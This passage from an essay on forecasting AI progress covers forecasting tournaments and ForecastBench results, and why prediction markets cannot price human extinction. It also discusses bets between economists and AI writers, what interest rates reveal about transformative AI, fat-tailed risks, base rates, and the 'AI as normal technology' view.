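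Such examples influenced the tournament's sceptics. According to Hadshar's summary of the arguments, one team argued that bold claims about imminent AGI, such as Ray Kurzweil's, had not come true. Kurzweil is an odd example, because his best-known date for human-level AI is 2029, which was still seven years away at the time.

Checking every question on a platform is a fairer way to learn whether forecasters more often overestimate or underestimate AI progress than listing famous misses, because people remember the forecasts that failed badly. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a July 2021 review that did roughly this for 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus. It found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. The big underestimates of the next few years therefore fit better with a change in the pace of AI that forecasters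 were slow to notice than with a long-standing habit, though 64 questions are too few to be sure.

The overestimates also tend to concern changes that depend on more than a model's abilities. A model can set a benchmark record the day its developer runs the test, but putting a million robotaxis on the road requires factories, regulatory approval and willing passengers, and a hospital that replaces its radiologists has to answer for mistakes. The tournament's climate results fit this pattern, since cheap hydrogen and carbon capture also require large amounts of new equipment. Forecasters may therefore underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how soon it changes the economy.

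That guess rests on thin evidence. The hydrogen example isn't about AI, and the robotaxi and radiologist predictions came from individuals who had a stake in the technology or were very enthusiastic about it, not from a panel of forecasters. Hinton's forecast was also partly about capability. The tournament has questions that would test the guess better, on labour-force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services, but they don't resolve until 2030.

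### Forecasting as a test case in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares how well language models and superforecasters predict events. In October 2025 the institute extended the trend in the models' scores in a straight line and estimated that they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 it published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The estimate was about four months too late, well within the interval. A forecast of no change would have kept the superforecasters ahead.

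Metaculus's comparisons were harder to predict. Its team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points per question in four tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025. A forecast based on either the average or the trend of those leads would have missed the spring 2026 result, when the professionals led by 1.25 points, too small a margin to distinguish from zero.

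Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity. It says language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its own client work, though it concedes the sample is small, and it cites the professionals' large leads on Metaculus. The spring result greatly weakens that last argument. A better objection is that Metaculus's questions that spring all resolved within months, so they show little about how well either side forecasts over five or ten years.

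Forecasters have corrected in at least one sense. By late 2025 the institute was projecting steady improvement in AI, and the projection held up reasonably well. It is harder to tell from one-off tournaments whether experts more broadly have adjusted. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who make new forecasts roughly every month. Repeated forecasts from the same people can show whether they raise their estimates after a surprise, and by how much.

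The 2022 forecasts remain unchanged. One of the questions due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

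## Arguments about cases that no betting record can settle

### Why markets can't price extinction

Suppose people can bet on whether humanity will go extinct within a year. A No share pays $1 if humanity survives. A Yes share pays $1 only if humanity goes extinct, when nobody would be alive to spend it, so the share is worth nothing to its holder at settlement.

Suppose one trader thinks extinction is impossible and another gives it a 20% chance. Either could put 95.2 cents in a savings account at 5% and have $1 in a year, provided humanity survives. A No share at 95.2 cents offers the same deal. Both traders should value No at about 95 cents, which leaves Yes at about 5 cents whatever they believe. The price reflects the settlement discount and is almost no evidence about the chance of extinction.

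A trader could still buy Yes, hoping to sell it once other people get more frightened. *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* (Zucker, 2026) mentions this incentive in a footnote about Metaculus, where forecasters can gain by guessing which way the odds will move. But that rewards predicting other forecasters' opinions.

The record of markets on human extinction can't show whether their odds were well calibrated either, because nobody would be left to record a Yes. Any hundred we could look back on would all have resolved No, whether the risk each time had been one in a million or one in twenty. Philosophers disagree about how far survival itself counts as evidence that the risk was low, but the calibration problem remains on either view.

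### Paying the pessimist first

The optimist can get round the problem by paying in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

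Doubling your money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year. Caplan describes the deal as mainly a bet that interest rates after inflation stay below that level. His estimate of the risk that the world ends hardly matters, because his other investments would then be worthless too, but he does need Yudkowsky to pay him.

Yudkowsky's side is harder to interpret. If he could have borrowed $100 at 2% above inflation, he would owe about $129 in 2030, and the bank, like Caplan, couldn't collect if the world had ended. The loan would therefore be better than the bet however likely he thought doom was. If he couldn't borrow, and valued future money at 2% less for each year of waiting, the bet would be worth taking only if he put doom at 35% or more. At 5.5% a year, any chance above zero would be enough. We'd have to know a lot about his finances to infer a probability from the bet. He also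 said he wanted to turn Caplan's habit of winning bets to the world's advantage, a motive unrelated to the odds.

Larger bets raise a credit problem. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a €10,000 version that runs to the end of 2027. Colbourn thought that AGI was zero to five years away and would bring doom with a probability of about 90%. The other party put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. People who disagree that much can easily find odds they both accept, but the optimist has to trust that someone who expects the world to end will still be able to pay if it doesn't.

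### Betting on warning signs

Traders could instead bet on something that would probably come before extinction, such as an AI system causing a disaster that kills a thousand people. Winners could spend the money, so the price would give some indication of how likely traders thought the disaster was. It would still be hard to infer the probability of extinction from the probability of that disaster.

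Suppose a market gives the disaster a 10% chance. If a fifth of such disasters led to extinction, and extinction never happened without one, the risk of extinction would be 2%. But if extinction also had a 5% chance when no such disaster came first, the total would be 6.5%, and the market price would not measure most of that risk. A disaster could also serve as a warning. If it scared governments into acting, it could leave humanity safer than a quiet decade would, so a rising price might even mean that extinction had become less likely.

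### What interest rates can reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using the bond market. People save in order to spend later. If they expect to be far richer in twenty years, or dead, they have less reason to save, and borrowers have to offer them a higher return. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, puts this roughly as

real interest rate = impatience + *θ* × growth + yearly risk of extinction

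where growth is growth in consumption per person, and *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and *θ* at 1, the rate is 3%. If investors were certain that consumption would grow by 30% a year, it would be 31%. Share prices are harder to read, because extinction risk lowers them while fast growth might raise them. Interest rates go up in both cases.

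Chow and colleagues support the theory with inflation-linked bonds from four rich countries and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. In both datasets, higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates. Neither includes a world economy growing at close to 30%.

Chow and colleagues first posted the argument online when rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. Rates have risen since. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range. He thought that this rate ruled out extreme growth in the near term, but that nobody could tell from it whether growth would be 3% or 5%.

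The argument is weaker still against moderate probabilities. Suppose investors think there is a 20% chance that money from a 30-year bond will be useless to them, because they will be dead or fabulously rich. They should pay about 20% less for the bond, which adds only about 0.75 percentage points to its yearly yield. Government deficits could easily cause a change that small. If investors saw the same 20% chance within ten years, the yield on a ten-year bond would rise by more than 2 points, which would be harder to miss. So interest rates are decent evidence that investors don't confidently expect upheaval soon, but poor evidence against a one-in-five chance of it over a generation.

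### Why are rates rising?

By August 2026 the 30-year real yield was near 3%. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that investors attribute much of the rise to heavy borrowing by governments and technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar firms had issued almost $220 billion of bonds that year, double the total for all of 2025. The ten-year real yield reached 2.92% on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up even if the data centres turn out to be a waste of money, so the rise doesn't show that savers expect AI to make them rich or kill them.

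*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) tests directly whether AI news raised the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates put this rate about a percentage point higher than in 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch added up its movements in the three-day windows around AI model releases, which should have been upward if AI news had driven the rise. All four of their estimates of the rate fell over these windows, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. The method would miss a belief that spread slowly between releases, and Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that they may have picked the wrong events.

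*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found a move in the same direction in ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds. Long-term yields fell in the weeks surrounding 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases that brought Metaculus forecasters' date for general AI closer. With windows of 15 trading days either side of a release, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, the overall fall is statistically significant at the 5% level under one of the paper's two tests, but only at the 10% level under the other. With 30-day windows, it isn't significant under either.

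On the simplest reading, each release led investors to expect slightly slower growth, by about 0.05 points a year, or to think an extreme outcome slightly less likely. It would be odd for good news about AI to do either. Economists have proposed other explanations:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while leaving the people who set bond prices worse off. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. An earlier model by Maresca (2025) had pushed rates up, as households raced to accumulate wealth before the technology arrived.
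- Faster growth may make government debt safer. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American debt, because tax revenue grows with the economy and most spending doesn't.
- The kind of release may matter. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) follows up the puzzle, and Andrews and Farboodi report its finding that yields rise around the release of models anyone can download.

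A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* objected to the theory itself, suggesting that AI might lengthen lives and so make money worth more in the future. Someone who expects to be able to buy an extra century of life should save for it, which would push rates down.

A calm bond market is weak evidence for the slogan if even the direction of the effect is in dispute. A trader who expects doom also can't easily correct the market, because a bet on rising rates pays only if other investors come to share that view in time for the trader to spend the winnings.

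### Being right 99 times in 100

A bet on whether something happens ignores how bad it would be, and extinction is an extreme case of this problem. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader known for his work on extreme events, and Philip Tetlock, who ran the Good Judgment Project, described the problem in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). A yes-or-no bet pays a fixed amount, while people's losses in life depend on the size of the event. This difference is greatest when rare extreme events account for much of the total effect, a pattern known as fat tails.

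Suppose a factory by the sea gets 100 flood warnings, and one of them is real. Moving the stock to higher ground costs $10,000 each time, and a flood would ruin $5 million of stock left in place. A manager who ignores every warning is right 99 times, saves $1 million in moving costs and loses $5 million in the flood. A trader who buys No at 98 cents on each warning gains 2 cents 99 times and loses 98 cents once, for a profit of $1. The trader would make the same profit even if the flood were ten times as destructive and the manager lost $50 million.

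Defenders of the betting rule can fairly reply that fat tails don't make No a bad bet, because a buyer can lose no more than the price of a No share. Fatter tails can even help people who bet against moderately large events, because those events become less common even as rare disasters become far more common. On a bell curve, a result lands more than one standard deviation above average 16% of the time, and more than five standard deviations above average about 1 time in 3.5 million. On a common fat-tailed curve with the same standard deviation (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom), the figures are 9% and about 1 in 600.

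The cap only protects traders who keep their stakes small, since a single war can make dozens of No shares worthless at once. It doesn't protect the factory at all. The manager should move the stock whenever the chance of a flood times the damage exceeds the cost of moving. Here the expected damage is $50,000 and moving costs $10,000. The trader's winning record is a poor guide to how much to prepare, because it doesn't measure the damage.

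### The guard who always blames the wind

In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a security guard who always decides it's the wind when he hears a noise at night. The guard is right nearly every time, but a rock with "it's the wind" painted on it would do the job just as well. Alexander's other examples include a futurist who dismisses every prediction of dramatic change.

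Alexander worries more about how other people use such experts. Someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing is wrong might consult several specialists, hear them all agree and become even more certain. If each specialist was only repeating the base rate, their agreement provided no new evidence. The same could happen with a prediction market if most of the money came from people who bought No without reading the question.

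Zucker applies a similar criticism to Covid. On 31 January 2020, Vox tweeted that the virus wouldn't become a deadly pandemic. In early February, its reporter Kelsey Piper told her family to plan for quarantine, but she was more cautious in print because she didn't want to sound alarmist. Zucker grants that on most days it is reasonable to assume things will carry on roughly as before, but objects that when there is no relevant history, people treat this assumption as a finding and wait for proof that it is wrong.

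Zucker argues that even a modest chance that AI will bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution should dominate planning. This argument is too hasty, because the same reasoning would let any sufficiently grand prediction dominate, and a planner also has to know which preparations would help. His probabilities come from 269 Metaculus forecasters, who gave a 12% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2050. He recommends such forecasts because they are well calibrated, but their calibration was measured on questions that resolved, and if AI did cause human extinction, nobody would be left to resolve this one.

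### What a base rate assumes

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating the chance of something that has never happened by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the share of successes. If an event hasn't occurred in 100 years, its chance next year is (0 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2), or 1/102, a little under 1%. That seems sensible for an event we know nothing else about.

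The rule assumes that every year in the record had the same unknown chance. For AI, the estimate depends on which year the count starts. If it starts with the field's founding in 1956, 70 years without transformative AI give a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year. If it starts with ChatGPT's release, the four years since then give 1/6, or about 17%. Neither figure deserves much trust. Anyone who quotes the lower one is assuming that the AI of the 1970s was about as likely to transform the world as today's, which is the point in dispute.

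### Which history does AI belong to?

Past technology scares are the natural reference class for a sceptic. The millennium bug didn't stop the world's computers, and the famines that Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 didn't kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s. But people spent heavily on fixing the bug, so it is unclear whether it was a false alarm. The list of past scares is also biased because it omits warnings that were right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol, which we no longer think of as scares. Nor could it include a scare that ended in extinction, since nobody would have survived to record it.

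The long-run history of economic growth supports the opposite view. Income per person was roughly flat for thousands of years. Chow and colleagues write that growth then rose about tenfold with the industrial revolution, and some economists think AI could cause a similar rise. This history shows that a great acceleration is possible, but it is little help in predicting when one might happen. If we count farming and industry as two accelerations in 10,000 years, Laplace's rule gives about a 0.03% chance of another next year.

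A third option is to extend recent trends in AI. These trends have predicted the abilities of AI models much better than an assumption of no change has, as the ForecastBench projection showed. But they don't measure how offices and hospitals use the models.

The three histories conflict less than they seem to. Trends in capability are the best guide to what AI will be able to do in two years, while the history of growth is more relevant to how fast an economy could change if machines replaced most labour. Past technology scares mainly show that public alarm is seldom a good guide. None of the three histories settles how quickly new abilities turn into economic change.

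### The case for continuity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor address that question in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything over several decades. In a follow-up that September, they stressed that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to face similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence. They also doubt that tests measure what matters.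 A model can pass the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job, because much of the job is hard to turn into exam questions.

This argument is much better than the slogan because it gives a reason for expecting slow change. It also allows for rapid progress in the models, so a new benchmark record doesn't refute it. So far, the economy has largely fit the argument. In August 2026, one of Robertson's sources, the investment chief Ashok Bhatia, put American growth at 1.5% to 2%.

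The record of past claims that "this time is different" also supports the rule. American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, through the arrival of electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers. Anyone who announced at any of these points that growth was about to explode would have been wrong. Caplan takes a similar view in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, where he predicts that AI will take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. He has staked $5,000 on this view in a bet that runs to the end of 2044.

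Predictions of radical change are usually wrong, but an observer in 1760 could have used that base rate to dismiss the industrial revolution. It is a good reason to start from a low probability, but evidence should be able to change that estimate. The evidence can be slow to arrive because productivity figures come with long lags and heavy revisions, according to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026). In the first American survey after ChatGPT's release, professional forecasters lowered their outlook for productivity growth to 1.3%, and they didn't begin to raise it until a year later.

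The speed of AI adoption depends mainly on whether AI can do the slow work of reorganising businesses itself. Electric motors couldn't redesign a factory. If AI agents can plan the reorganisation, write the software and train the staff, or start new companies that have nothing to reorganise, adoption could be much faster than it was for electricity. But if it depends on how quickly customers, courts and regulators act, better models will help only a little.

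A bet from August 2026 may help to decide this. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, at any time by the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Nobody has to put up the money in advance, so there is no settlement discount, but each side has to trust the other to pay.

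The odds of 4 to 1 imply a 20% chance only if a dollar is equally useful in both outcomes. If explosive growth made everyone so rich that a dollar was worth half as much to them, the break-even chance would be 33%. This is a milder form of the problem with extinction markets, since either side can collect if it wins. The bet is also only about the economy, so Moll and Ho would win if AI automated most scientific research by 2033 but American incomes still grew by 3% a year.
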